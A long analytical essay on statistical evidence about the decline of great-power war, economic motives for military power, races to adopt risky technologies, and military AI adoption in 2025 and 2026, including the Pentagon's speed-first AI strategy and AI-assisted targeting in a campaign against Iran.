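War deaths have a heavy tail, meaning that the extreme cases are rare but so large that they dominate the total. Clauset, a computer scientist, analyzes the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War data, a standard list of wars that killed at least 1,000 people in battle. Three-quarters of these wars caused fewer than 26,625 battle deaths each. Together they killed fewer than 1.9 million people, compared with 16.6 million in the Second World War.

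Above about 7,000 deaths, the death tolls of wars follow a power law. The chance that a war kills at least *x* people is proportional to *x* raised to the power −0.53. Wars at least ten times as deadly are therefore about 30 percent as common, and wars at least a hundred times as deadly are about 9 percent as common. Human heights vary far less, and nobody is twice as tall as average. Clauset calculates that if heights followed a power law with the same average, 180 million Americans would be about 17 centimeters tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

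Most wars are small and huge ones are rare, so someone who looks at a few decades may see only small wars and wrongly conclude that huge ones no longer happen. The average number of deaths per war is also a poor guide, because it falls gradually for years and then jumps when a huge war occurs.

### How surprising is the long peace?

Major wars are so rare that a decline in them is hard to detect statistically. Suppose that they begin at random, with the same chance every year, and occur once every *T* years on average. The probability of *t* years without one is then e^(−*t*/*T*). The table gives this probability for the 81 years from 1945 to 2026, and for the 73 years since the Korean War ended, which is the relevant period if China counts as a great power in 1950.

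| Average gap between major wars | Chance of none in 81 years | Chance of none in 73 years |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 4% | 5% |
| 50 years | 20% | 23% |
| 100 years | 44% | 48% |

The long peace would be hard to attribute to chance if major wars used to occur every 25 years, but unsurprising if they occurred once a century.

The estimated chance of a long peace depends on which past wars are used to set the rate. Levy counts nine wars in 480 years that drew in almost all the great powers, or one every 53 years. At that rate, the chance of 81 years without one is about 22 percent. But a war counts as major if there is at least one great power on each side, and at least six such wars took place between 1815 and 1945: the Crimean War, France's war with Austria in 1859, Prussia's wars with Austria and France, and the two world wars. Russia's war with Japan in 1904 makes seven if Japan was already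 a great power. That is roughly one every 20 years, and at that rate the chance of 81 years without one is only 2 or 3 percent.

On the definition used here, luck alone looks like a poor explanation, but the calculation probably overstates the case against luck. Four of those wars began within 17 years of each other, and when wars cluster, long gaps between them are more common than the formula implies. People also started asking whether the peace was unusual only after it had lasted a long time.

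There are also fewer great powers than there were in 1914. There were eight then (Europe's main powers, Japan and the United States), which made 28 pairs that could have fought. Tse counts five today, which makes ten pairs, and the United States, Britain and France, which are allies, account for three of them. Major war could therefore have become rarer even if China and Russia are no less willing to fight than the great powers of 1914 were.

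*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, concludes in its section on war that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically. It quotes a writer of the 1850s, Henry Thomas Buckle, who drew hope from an earlier long peace. Buckle thought wars had been growing less frequent for a very long period, and wrote that until the Crimean War his country had been at peace for nearly forty years, "a circumstance unparalleled" in history.

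Eighty-one years without a major war is some evidence that such wars have become rarer, but not enough for a government to base its defense on. Suppose major wars once came every 50 years on average, and the average gap may since have lengthened to 200. The chance of 81 peaceful years is 20 percent if nothing changed and 67 percent if the gap lengthened. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now put the probability of a change at about 77 percent.

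### Two thousand years of conflict

Pasquale Cirillo, a statistician, and Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, made the best-known criticism of the idea of a long peace. They collected data on 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. The list includes civil wars and, to match earlier studies, mass killings by dictators such as Stalin and Mao.

No war can kill more people than are alive, but Cirillo and Taleb's data, taken at face value, imply that the average conflict kills an infinite number. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretch the scale of deaths near its upper limit, the world's population of 7.2 billion. On the new scale, a war that killed 70 million people still counts as about 70 million, one that killed half the world's population counts as about 5 billion, and one that killed everyone would count as infinite. They fit standard models of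 extreme events to the stretched numbers and then convert the results back to the original scale.

The estimated true average death toll is at least 1.5 times the average in the historical record, because the record probably doesn't contain the worst war that could have happened. Estimates of the danger based on past deaths will therefore usually be too low, and a quiet period makes the error larger.

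They also found no trend in how often there were large wars over the last 500 years, for which the records are better. Large wars seemed to occur at random at a steady rate. Their estimates of the danger hardly changed when they varied each death toll between its lowest and highest figures, or when they assumed that a third of the conflicts were missing. These checks matter because historians disagree about most of the death tolls. Taleb's later book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), repeats the conclusion that the risk of violent conflict has not been falling.

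Pinker answered an earlier version of Taleb's criticism in 2012. He replied that his book mostly described what had happened, that he had discussed the heavy tail of war deaths, and that he had never claimed a catastrophic war was now impossible. This is a fair defense of the book. But premise 7 is that states have less to fear, and supporting it takes more than a description of the past. The danger states face could be unchanged even if every number in Pinker's book is correct.

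Cirillo and Taleb's results weaken premise 5 less than they seem to. Very few of their 565 conflicts are major wars, and the data also include rebellions, civil wars and purges, so their tests could miss a sharp fall in wars between great powers. The results show that the world as a whole may be no safer from mass violence, not that wars between great powers are as frequent as before.

### How long the peace would have to last

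Clauset's study, which covers only wars between states, tests a model that the English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the mid-20th century. In this model, wars begin at random at a constant rate and their sizes follow a power law. Clauset found that the wars from 1823 to 2003 fit both parts well, with a new war every 1.91 years on average. The result repeats work he first published in 2018.

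He then asked whether the period after 1940 was unusually peaceful. He called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which put it in the deadliest quarter of wars.

| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Large wars became half as common after 1940. To test whether chance could explain this, Clauset simulated histories in which every war kept its real starting date but was given a size drawn at random from the real sizes. In 62 percent of the simulations, there was a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, so the long peace is ordinary by this test. The era of the world wars is somewhat unusual, since only 11 percent of the simulations had a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939.

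Clauset also calculated how long the peace would have to last to be convincing. If large wars keep occurring once every 12.8 years, the pattern will not pass the usual test of statistical significance until about 2103. Even with no large wars after 2003, a scenario since ruled out by Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it would have passed only a few decades sooner.

Clauset's simulations count a peaceful stretch anywhere in the 181 years, which is the right test if people noticed the peace first and looked for causes afterward. But someone who thinks nuclear weapons caused the peace has a reason to start counting in 1945. Chance is less likely to produce a quiet period that starts on a date chosen in advance, so as a test of the nuclear explanation, the 62 percent figure overstates how likely chance was to produce the peace.

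More generally, we cannot learn much after 60 years from a test that needs about 160 to detect a halving of the rate. Clauset accepts that the underlying danger may have changed and says only that the change cannot have been dramatic. His large wars also include some between states that were not great powers, such as the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, so like Cirillo and Taleb, he could miss a decline confined to the great powers.

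If nothing has changed, his model gives a 43 percent chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any 100 years. Over the 20 years that a government might spend developing a major weapon, the chance is about 11 percent. In a 2015 poll that Tse describes, 50 international relations specialists estimated a similar risk. Their median estimate was a 5 percent chance that, within 20 years, a nuclear war between great powers would kill at least 80 million people.

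The difference between 11 percent and 5 percent may matter less to premise 7 than the statisticians' dispute suggests. A government that believed the lower number would still face a 1 in 20 chance of losing its cities. A careful leader might not feel free to ignore a rival's new weapons until peace was much more certain than anyone can now demonstrate.

### Fewer wars or smaller ones

Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, separated the chance that a war starts from its deadliness once it has begun. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he argued that neither shows a long decline. States that could plausibly fight used force against each other no less often after 1945, and the rate dropped clearly only when the Cold War ended.

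Braumoeller compared the power law for the deadliness of wars up to 1945 with the one for wars since. According to the *Hemoclysm Working Paper*, neither he nor Clauset could reject the hypothesis that the slope was the same in both periods, and both took this as a sign of continuity. If they are right, a war that starts tomorrow is as likely to become extremely deadly as one that started in 1900.

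However, this comparison would miss quite large improvements. Suppose the exponent for wars since 1945 had changed from −0.53 to −0.7. Of the wars that killed at least 10,000 people, the share that killed at least a million would fall from about 9 percent to 4 percent. But with about 25 sizable wars in each period, the margin of error on the difference between the two exponents is about twice the change, so the test would usually miss it.

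Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the same records to look for a change-point, the year that best divides a series into two periods with different patterns. They took 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, fitted one model to the wars before each possible year and another to those after it, and compared how well each division explained the data. They also modeled wars of all sizes, not just the largest, which gave them more information.

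The team found evidence that the series had changed, contrary to Clauset, and that 1950 was the most likely date. Wars after that year tended to kill fewer people. Nils Lid Hjort, one of the two statisticians on the team, told the University of Oslo magazine Apollon that the Korean War was the best guess for the turning point but that 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War was also possible. The team's earlier analysis had pointed to 1965, according to PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*.

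Other researchers have looked for turning points and found different ones. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), by mathematicians at the University of York, reports an improvement in the 1830s and another over roughly the last 30 years. It also describes a test by Spagat and van Weezel, who compared large wars before and after 1945 or 1950 and found a significant change for some definitions of a large war but not for others.

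Most researchers who allow for a change-point have therefore found one, which makes it harder to argue that nothing has changed. But their dates range from 1945 to about 1990. A change around 1945 or 1950 would fit the arrival of nuclear weapons, while one around 1990 would fit the end of a particular rivalry, in which case the improvement could vanish if another rivalry took its place.

These studies also measure the size of wars after they have started. A leader deciding whether to rush a weapon into service would want to know whether a war is coming, and couldn't tell that from a fall in battle deaths.

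### Medicine and other reasons for fewer deaths

Battle deaths can fall even if soldiers fight as much as ever. Fazal has argued that one reason is better military medicine, which saves soldiers whose wounds would once have killed them. If 4,000 soldiers are hit in a campaign and a quarter of them die, the death toll is 1,000 and the campaign counts as a war. If surgeons and helicopters reduce the share who die to a tenth, the toll is 400 and the same campaign no longer counts as a war.

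Better medical care saves wounded soldiers who would once have died, so small declines in battle deaths, including some that the change-point studies detect, may not reflect less fighting. It can't explain why great powers stopped fighting each other, because a war between them would cause more than 1,000 deaths within days however good the hospitals were.

This fits Fazal's conclusion in *Is War in Decline?* that only great-power war has clearly declined. She adds that the international norms, laws and institutions that many people credit with reducing war have mostly changed how governments talk about it. Russia's government, for example, called its invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation" and prosecuted Russians who called it a war. If she is right, some of the apparent decline exists only because governments avoid calling their wars wars, and a leader who believes them will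 underestimate the danger of war.

### The wars of 2025

In June 2026, Uppsala University reported that 65 conflicts in 2025 had a state on at least one side, the most since its data begin in 1946. Thirteen of them were wars, with at least 1,000 battle deaths each, the most wars since 1992. The number of interstate conflicts rose from two in 2023 to four in 2024 and a record eight in 2025.

About 244,600 people died in organized violence of all kinds. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026), a Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) report that uses Uppsala's data, breaks down this total. About 153,000 people died in conflicts that involved a state and 14,500 in fighting between other groups, such as drug cartels. Another 76,500, mainly in Sudan, were victims of one-sided violence, in which armed groups or governments kill civilians. Press reports and summaries often call the whole total battle deaths,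 although it includes these killings of civilians.

The death toll was about 58,000 higher than in 2024, according to NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026). But one-sided killings rose by about 62,000, so deaths in fighting must have fallen slightly. The sharp rise in the total reflects atrocities in Sudan and provides very little evidence about war between states.

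Summaries also disagree about how deadly 2025 was. Uppsala calls it the second deadliest year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994, while Rustad calls it the third deadliest since the Cold War. DW's *'Conflict Trends': Civil wars, international fights hit high* (2026) reports that only 1994 and 2021 were worse, so both can be right. NPR overlooks 2021 when it calls the toll the highest since 1994. PRIO's *Conflict trends* page gives more than 255,000 deaths, about 10,000 more than the report's summary.

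SIPRI's *Global trends in armed conflict* (2026) uses different methods and finds that deaths fell by about 4 percent, from 249,000 to 238,000. It counts six interstate conflicts, also double the previous year's number. Both institutes count five of these: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, India and Pakistan, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and Cambodia and Thailand. SIPRI's sixth is the fighting between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Uppsala omits that but includes Israel's conflicts with Syria and Yemen, as well as the American and British strikes on Yemen.

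Both Yemeni cases count as interstate conflicts only if the Houthis, the target of the strikes, are treated as Yemen's government. Most governments regard them as rebels, but according to UCDP's *United Kingdom, United States of America* entry, Uppsala's researchers have treated them as the government since they captured the capital. Without these two cases, Uppsala's list would have six interstate conflicts instead of eight.

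Only two of the eight conflicts appear to have reached 1,000 deaths, the threshold for a war. Russia's war with Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62 percent of the year's battle deaths. UCDP puts the toll of the conflict between Iran and Israel at 1,222, most of it presumably from the Twelve-Day War in June. The strikes on Yemen killed nearly 800 people between March and May. Two rounds of fighting on the border between Cambodia and Thailand killed about 250, according to UCDP. India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire after four days.

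None of the eight conflicts had great powers on both sides, so even the worst year for interstate conflict in Uppsala's records does not contradict premise 5. But great powers still did much of the fighting, which would not appear in a count of major wars. Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and Britain bombed Yemen, and SIPRI lists the United States alongside Israel against Iran. Rustad notes that the United States went to war with Iran again in 2026.

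The war in Ukraine is the one that could most easily have become a major war, because the United States and its allies armed one side while Russia fought on the other. None of the statistical models has a category for such a war. In Clauset's model it is one more large interstate war, and the number of those is about what he would expect for the period. It is not included in the count of major wars. But governments in Moscow, Washington and Beijing have been able to watch for years how modern weapons perform against a capable army, and have had to consider how they would do in the same position.

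## Whether states now put wealth before military power

War statistics cannot show whether states now put wealth before military power (premise 6). The premise could mean that states want wealth because prosperity pleases voters and keeps governments in office, or because a rich country can build more and better weapons later. Or states may use trade and finance to coerce each other, by cutting a rival off from something it needs.

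These motives predict different behavior toward risky technology. A state that only wants to be rich should hurry to adopt profitable technologies and neglect the rest. It should also be fairly happy to see other countries adopt them, because richer countries can buy more from it. A state building up wealth for a later contest would adopt many of the same technologies but try to keep them from its rivals. It might put off buying expensive weapons for years and then want them quickly. A state that fears economic coercion should rush to make its own version of anything a rival could deny it, even if that version is worse. Premise 7 follows most easily if states want wealth for its own sake, and even then mainly for technologies with little commercial value.

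### Why conquest stopped paying

The political scientist Richard Rosecrance argued in *The Rise of the Trading State* (1986) that states could get ahead by taking territory or by trading, and that trading had become the better choice. His models were Japan and West Germany, which had lost a war for territory and then prospered as exporters. A decade later he wrote that "developed countries would rather plumb the world market than acquire territory," a line that Gartzke quotes in *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict* (2023).

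Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, argues that four changes in production have together greatly reduced the gains from conquest, though he doesn't think any one of them is decisive. Firms spread their work across many countries, so an invader might capture factories that make only one part of a product. Firms also depend on alliances with foreign firms, which could end those alliances after an invasion. Investors can easily put their money in another country instead. And the richest economies depend on knowledge, which a conqueror can't carry away. Taiwan's chip factories are a present-day example, because they need machines, software and spare parts from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

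Brooks was answering Peter Liberman, who had argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a ruthless enough invader can still profit from an industrial country. Liberman studied five occupations and found, for example, that the Nazis suppressed resistance in Western Europe and extracted a great deal from its economies. Brooks objects that conquerors avoid countries that are hard to subdue, so Liberman's cases include France but not Britain. He also doubts that the Soviet Union profited from Eastern Europe. In 1988, the Soviet premier was shocked by an estimate that subsidies to these allies cost $17 billion a year.

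This dispute matters for premise 7 because, as Brooks notes, the profits of conquest affect how vigilant states have to be. If conquest is profitable, only deterrence and the cost of fighting keep the peace, and a state that falls behind militarily is in danger. A weak but rich state is safer if conquest is unprofitable. Brooks limits his conclusion to the most advanced economies. An invader can still seize oil fields and farmland, and may want territory for reasons other than profit, as with China's claim to Taiwan, which is older than the island's chip industry.

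### The capitalist peace

The political scientist Gartzke tested the link between wealth and peace statistically in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007). He found that economic development, free markets and similar interests between states are all associated with fewer militarized disputes or wars. He also found that these factors explain the peace among democracies that other scholars had credited to democracy itself.

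In his 2023 paper, Gartzke asks how many people die when developed states do fight. He expects fewer deaths because rich countries find it cheaper to buy resources than to seize them, so they have less reason to fight over territory, and wars over territory tend to be the bloodiest. Using three datasets on disputes and wars, the longest covering 1816 to 2000, he finds that development is associated with fewer battle deaths for both the developed state and its opponent. The opponent's lower losses are more surprising, because they should have been higher if development mainly made armies deadlier.

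The finding is fairly robust, but it does not hold in every version of the analysis. Gartzke also used models that separate the decision to fight from the number of deaths that follow. In the simplest of these, the effect was not significant until he controlled for population. The data end before the wars in Iraq and Ukraine. Gartzke attributes Russia's invasion of Ukraine partly to Russia's incomplete economic development, which fits his theory, but he made this argument after the invasion.

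Gartzke's theory gives less support to premise 7 than its name suggests. He argues that rich states have less reason to fight over land but fight more often over other countries' policies, sometimes far from home. He also notes that rich countries tend to replace soldiers with machines because labor is expensive. Such a country has a strong reason to adopt new weapons quickly, particularly ones that keep its own troops out of danger. Gartzke warns that wars between developed countries over fundamental issues will be horrendous. He thinks the two world wars were about who would decide how the international system worked. Many people in Washington and Beijing describe their own rivalry in similar terms.

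Hanania (2020), in *"Great Power Competition" as an Anachronism*, takes the argument for economic priority furthest. Writing for Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favors a more restrained foreign policy, he says great powers used to compete because they wanted land. By one count he cites, there were 92 territorial conflicts from 1648 to 1945, and 82 percent of them moved a border. Each state had to worry about its rivals' growth because rivals could turn wealth into armies. But he argues that China and Russia have no territorial disputes with the United States and that nuclear weapons guarantee neither will ever conquer it, so the United States has less to fear from their economic growth. He worries that talk of great-power competition will prevent cooperation on shared problems, including AI alignment.

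Hanania wrote this 15 months before Russia invaded Ukraine, and he treated the seizure of Crimea as the one notable exception to the end of conquest. The invasion weakens his claim about territory, but he could still say that it didn't threaten American soil. He opens by quoting Mark Esper, then the US defense secretary, who announced in 2020 that "we are now in an era of great power competition." If Hanania is right, American leaders were competing when they had little reason to. That creates a different problem for premise 7, because a mistaken fear can still drive a weapons program, as it did in the missile gap.

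### What states spend

Budgets are a better guide than speeches to what governments will give up for military power. The usual measure is the military burden, or military spending as a share of national output. In the United States, it was about 14 percent in 1953, during the Korean War, 9 percent in 1968 and 6 percent in 1986, according to American budget records. American intelligence agencies estimated the Soviet burden in the 1980s at around 15 percent or more, though nobody knew the true figure. The world's burden was roughly 3 percent when the Cold War ended.

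The table gives the newest figures from SIPRI (2026). The changes allow for inflation, and the numbers for China and Russia are estimates.

| | Spending in 2025 | Change, 2016–2025 | Burden in 2016 | Burden in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | $2,887 billion | +41% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| United States | $954 billion | +11% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| China | $336 billion | +62% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Russia | $190 billion | +96% | 5.4% | 7.5% |
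| Germany | $114 billion | +118% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | $89 billion | +32% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| France | $68 billion | +21% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Japan | $62 billion | +61% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Poland | $47 billion | +207% | 1.9% | 4.5% |

The military burden, or spending as a share of the economy, can fall while spending rises. American spending grew by 11 percent over the period, but the economy grew by roughly twice as much, so the burden fell. Spending is also higher today than in 1986, after inflation, but the economy has almost tripled since then, so the burden is about half as large.

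A low burden is therefore good evidence that a country is giving up less for its armed forces, and the burdens of the great powers, apart from Russia, are far below those of the worst Cold War years. But this is weak evidence that their rivals have less to fear. China's burden was the same in 2025 as in 2016, but its military spending was 62 percent higher. American planners worry about the ships and missiles this money buys, whatever its share of China's output. The dollar figure may also understate Chinese strength, since soldiers and shipyard workers cost less in China.

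We also can't infer from a country's military burden why it wants to be rich. A government that cared only about prosperity would keep military spending low and let the economy grow, but so would one that planned to become the strongest military power in 30 years. In both cases, money for chip factories and research doesn't count as military spending.

Recent trends count against premise 6. The world's military burden in 2025 was the highest since 2009, and military spending has grown for 11 years in a row. The burden has also risen in Germany and Japan, Rosecrance's model trading states. Germany's passed 2 percent in 2025 for the first time since 1990, and the government has exempted military spending above 1 percent of output from its limit on borrowing. Japan's is the highest since 1958. Britain has cut foreign aid to pay for its armed forces. All three are still rich trading countries,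 but they no longer seem to think trade will keep them safe.

The 29 European members of NATO spent $559 billion on their militaries in 2025, and by SIPRI's figures 22 of them spent at least 2 percent of output. In June 2025 the alliance set a target of 5 percent of output by 2035. At least 3.5 percent has to go to core military spending, and the rest can go to related purposes such as protecting infrastructure. The core spending alone would be a larger share of output than the United States spends on its military now. But NATO has given its members little guidance on what counts as related spending, and Italy reportedly tried to include a bridge to Sicily. Members had also promised in 2014 to reach 2 percent by 2024, and several still hadn't in 2025.

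American military spending fell by 7.5 percent in 2025, mainly because Congress had approved no new military aid for Ukraine, and SIPRI counts such aid as spending by the donor. The fall therefore doesn't mean that the United States felt safer. It went on investing in nuclear submarines and other advanced weapons.

None of these figures measures how much danger governments accept from their own technology. Russia has moved toward buying large numbers of cheap weapons, especially drones, because the war in Ukraine uses them up so fast. This is rapid adoption under pressure, as expected under premise 2. But a larger budget can also pay for longer testing, which an army short of money may skip.

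### What states say they want

Chinese leaders have been fairly open about treating wealth as a base for military power. In 1985 Deng Xiaoping told his generals to wait patiently for new equipment, because China could modernize its army only once it had a good economic foundation. According to SIPRI, Chinese military spending has since risen for 31 consecutive years, and the armed forces are supposed to complete their modernization by 2035. In the five-year plan it adopted in 2021, China told officials to coordinate development and security, but ranked neither above the other. China also tries to integrate civilian and military research so that each helps the other.

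American strategy also links wealth to military power. Donald Trump's 2017 national security strategy declared that "economic security is national security." His late-2025 strategy aims both to win the economic future in Asia and to deter a war there. Governments write these documents partly to impress voters and rivals, so the documents are weak evidence of what leaders would sacrifice. Still, it would be odd for both governments to keep describing wealth and military power as one goal if either saw a choice between them.

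American controls on chip exports show how hard it is to separate the pursuit of wealth from the pursuit of military power. The same chips can train an AI system to design drugs or to find military targets. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The following month the administration restricted exports of chip technology with potential military uses. These rules cost American firms sales, so a government interested only in short-term wealth would probably not have imposed them.

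Later decisions look more commercial. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips in China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, if the government received 25 percent. He seems to have been weighing both commercial gain and military risk, and there may be no fact about which he put first. A share of the revenue would hardly have made up for an unacceptable military danger, but a purely commercial policy would not have required him to exclude the best chips.

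States can also use trade as a weapon. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, cars and missiles, then suspended them after Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of the month. Threats like this push states to develop substitutes. When American restrictions cut the Chinese company Huawei off from foreign chipmakers, it worked with a domestic one and released a phone with a surprisingly advanced chip in 2023. Adopting the chip quickly wasn't dangerous, because a faulty phone chip usually does little harm. The same urgency would be more worrying if it sped up the adoption of a nuclear reactor or an AI system that controls a power grid.

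### When a leader keeps technology to itself

A state that wants only wealth has little reason to withhold a useful technology. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models when a state that also fears conflict would withhold one. In the model, a leading country decides whether to share a technology that helps a lagging country make both consumer goods and weapons. Each country then divides its resources between the two. Each keeps the consumer goods it has made if peace lasts, but if conflict breaks out, it gets a share of both countries' goods equal to its share of the weapons.

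Suppose that conflict is certain, the countries have equal resources, and the leader could produce 1 unit of goods if it made no weapons. If the laggard's technology is only 5 percent as good as the leader's, the leader can expect about 0.64 units. Sharing its technology would reduce this to 0.5, because the laggard would use much of its new capacity to arm. But if the laggard is a third as productive as the leader, the leader can expect only 0.33 units, because the laggard puts everything into weapons. Sharing would allow the laggard to make goods as well, raising the leader's expected amount to 0.5.

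In this example, the leader refuses to share if the laggard's technology is less than one-eighth as good as its own. With a 50 percent chance of peace, the cutoff falls to about one-twentieth, and if peace is certain, the leader has no reason to refuse. This fits one part of the reply, that safer states are more willing to let others have technology. The leader is also less willing to share when the laggard would struggle to use the technology. Camacho and colleagues call the result a "low-technology trap," in which a poor country stays poor because a richer one fears it.

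However, the basic model doesn't explain the chip controls very well. It predicts that a leader will withhold technology from countries that are far behind but share it with a near-equal, and China is much closer to a near-equal. The leader shares partly because it expects to take some of the extra goods in a conflict. If Brooks is right that a modern economy is hard to plunder, this is a poor reason to share. Camacho and colleagues mention an exception. If each extra worker adds much less to the output of consumer goods than the one before, any improvement in the laggard's technology may hurt the leader, which would then refuse to share even with a near-equal. American officials also seem to fear that a small lead in some technologies would be militarily decisive, a possibility the model leaves out.

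Camacho and colleagues test their predictions with patents that inventors from one country filed in another between 1995 and 2018, using sanctions as a sign of possible conflict. Sanctions alone made no clear difference. But when a leader and a laggard had sanctions between them, doubling the gap in their patent counts was associated with about 6 percent fewer patents flowing to the laggard. Patents are an imperfect measure of shared technology, since firms file them abroad to protect products they expect to sell. The test also provides little evidence about the United States and China, because China is one of the ten biggest patenting countries in the data and so doesn't count as a laggard.

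A leading state that withholds technology could improve safety or worsen it. A lagging state without the best chips may take longer to build a dangerous system, but it may also build one with less help from people who have already learned how the technology fails. States that share technology can also share warnings about it, as when the United States discussed the coded locks on its nuclear weapons openly enough for the Soviets to learn of them.

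### Haste without an enemy

States that wanted only wealth might still rush to adopt risky technologies, as in the earlier example of a race without enmity. The first firm to sell a new product can set the standard that others have to follow, and it learns from its customers while its rivals are still testing. Governments want that firm to be in their own country because it brings jobs and tax revenue. A race for a very valuable technology could therefore be as reckless as an arms race, in which case premise 7 would be wrong about the technologies that matter most.

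The usual answer is that companies suffer commercially when they are careless. An unsafe product leads to lawsuits and lost customers, and regulators can take it off the market. Generals face much less of this pressure. The history of the first jet airliner, the Comet, supports this argument. Britain's de Havilland put it into service in 1952, years ahead of its American competitors. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954 because of metal fatigue, which engineers did not yet understand well. Airlines waited for a redesign, and by the time it was ready, Boeing was about to introduce the larger 707, which took most of the market.

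But customers and courts act after people have died. In 2011 Boeing hurried to update its 737 because Airbus was winning orders with a more efficient plane. The new version, the 737 MAX, had software that could push the nose down when a single sensor failed. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A US House committee later blamed competition with Airbus, among other causes, and found that the Federal Aviation Administration had left too much of the safety work to Boeing. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, but the risk of such losses had not made it careful beforehand.

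The 737 MAX also shows why it helps to have regulators in more than one country. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and most of the world followed. The United States, whose manufacturer was losing money, grounded it two days after China. An airliner has to satisfy regulators wherever it lands, so a lenient government can't protect its manufacturer for long. Most new technologies don't face this check, and a country can use its own system at home without other countries' approval.

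Governments can also remove the penalties when they want a technology badly enough. In the 1950s American companies hesitated to build nuclear power plants because an accident could have bankrupted them, and insurers would cover only a small part of the risk. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's total liability for an accident to $560 million and had the government pay most of it. The law ensured that victims would get some compensation, but companies no longer had to worry about the worst accidents. Even without such a limit, lawsuits could not deter a firm from risking a worldwide disaster, because it can lose no more than it owns.

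Still, a careless firm in an economic race can usually be held liable for the harm it causes, while American law gives military contractors an extra defense. In 1983 a Marine helicopter pilot, David Boyle, survived a crash off the coast of Virginia but drowned inside the aircraft. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, against the pressure of the water. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that a contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that only it knew about. An airline passenger's family would not have faced that obstacle. If states moved their rivalry from weapons to commerce, they would probably rush just as hard for the most valuable technologies, but more of the people they hurt could sue.

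## Military AI in 2025 and 2026

Armed forces buy their most capable AI models from companies that also compete for civilian customers, so the commercial and military races now overlap. Because the technology is new, officials are still deciding which risks to accept, and we can compare what they say about those risks with the systems they deploy.

### What the Pentagon ordered

Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, signed the Department of War's AI strategy on January 9, 2026. In a paragraph headed "Speed Wins," he ranked the risk of slowness above the risk of "imperfect alignment," and much of the rest of the strategy applies that ranking. Hegseth wanted new AI models in use "within 30 days of public release," and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. His list of "blockers"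 to eliminate included testing and certification. Staff were to rank AI projects "by speed and impact," and military exercises that made no meaningful use of AI would face a funding review. He asked for measurements of how quickly and how often people used AI and how much it helped their missions, but not of errors or accidents.

Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech about the strategy in which Hegseth said the department would treat testing barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences." The unclassified memo calls military AI a race but never names China, Russia or any other rival. It is good evidence that American officials think in terms of rivalry, but it doesn't show how far ahead or behind they believe anyone is.

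*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary, objects that the memo turns oversight from a baseline requirement into something negotiable. A defender of the memo could answer that the board cannot waive laws, and federal law still requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions. But those tests need staff, and in May 2025 the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper.

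In July 2026 the Navy and Marine Corps approved their own strategy, which again ranks slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes the strategy's main measure, the average time between collecting data and acting on it. The plan calls for warships to carry language models that keep working when an enemy jams communications. An "AI War Council" would approve wartime changes to the rules on data and deployment in advance, so the changes would get at least some review before a crisis.

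### Targeting in the Iran campaign

The United States began bombing Iran on February 28, seven weeks after Hegseth signed the memo. Its officers chose targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data on one screen. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains that Maven also suggests which unit should strike a target and with what weapon. Since late 2024 it has included Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, and commanders can use the two together to produce ranked lists of targets. But a person familiar with Claude's military uses told CBS News that its main task was to sift and summarize intelligence reports, and that people still decided what to hit.

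American forces struck roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign, more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Over 38 days, American forces struck about 13,000 targets. The Pentagon told Breaking Defense that classified use of Maven rose by 89 percent from one month to the next (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*).

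Steckler reports that an official at the agency that analyzes satellite imagery credited image-recognition software with raising the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and Claude with raising it to 5,000. American forces attacked an average of about 340 targets a day during the campaign, far fewer than the software could supply. Steckler adds that this speed has not produced strategic success, and compares it to the bombing of Vietnam.

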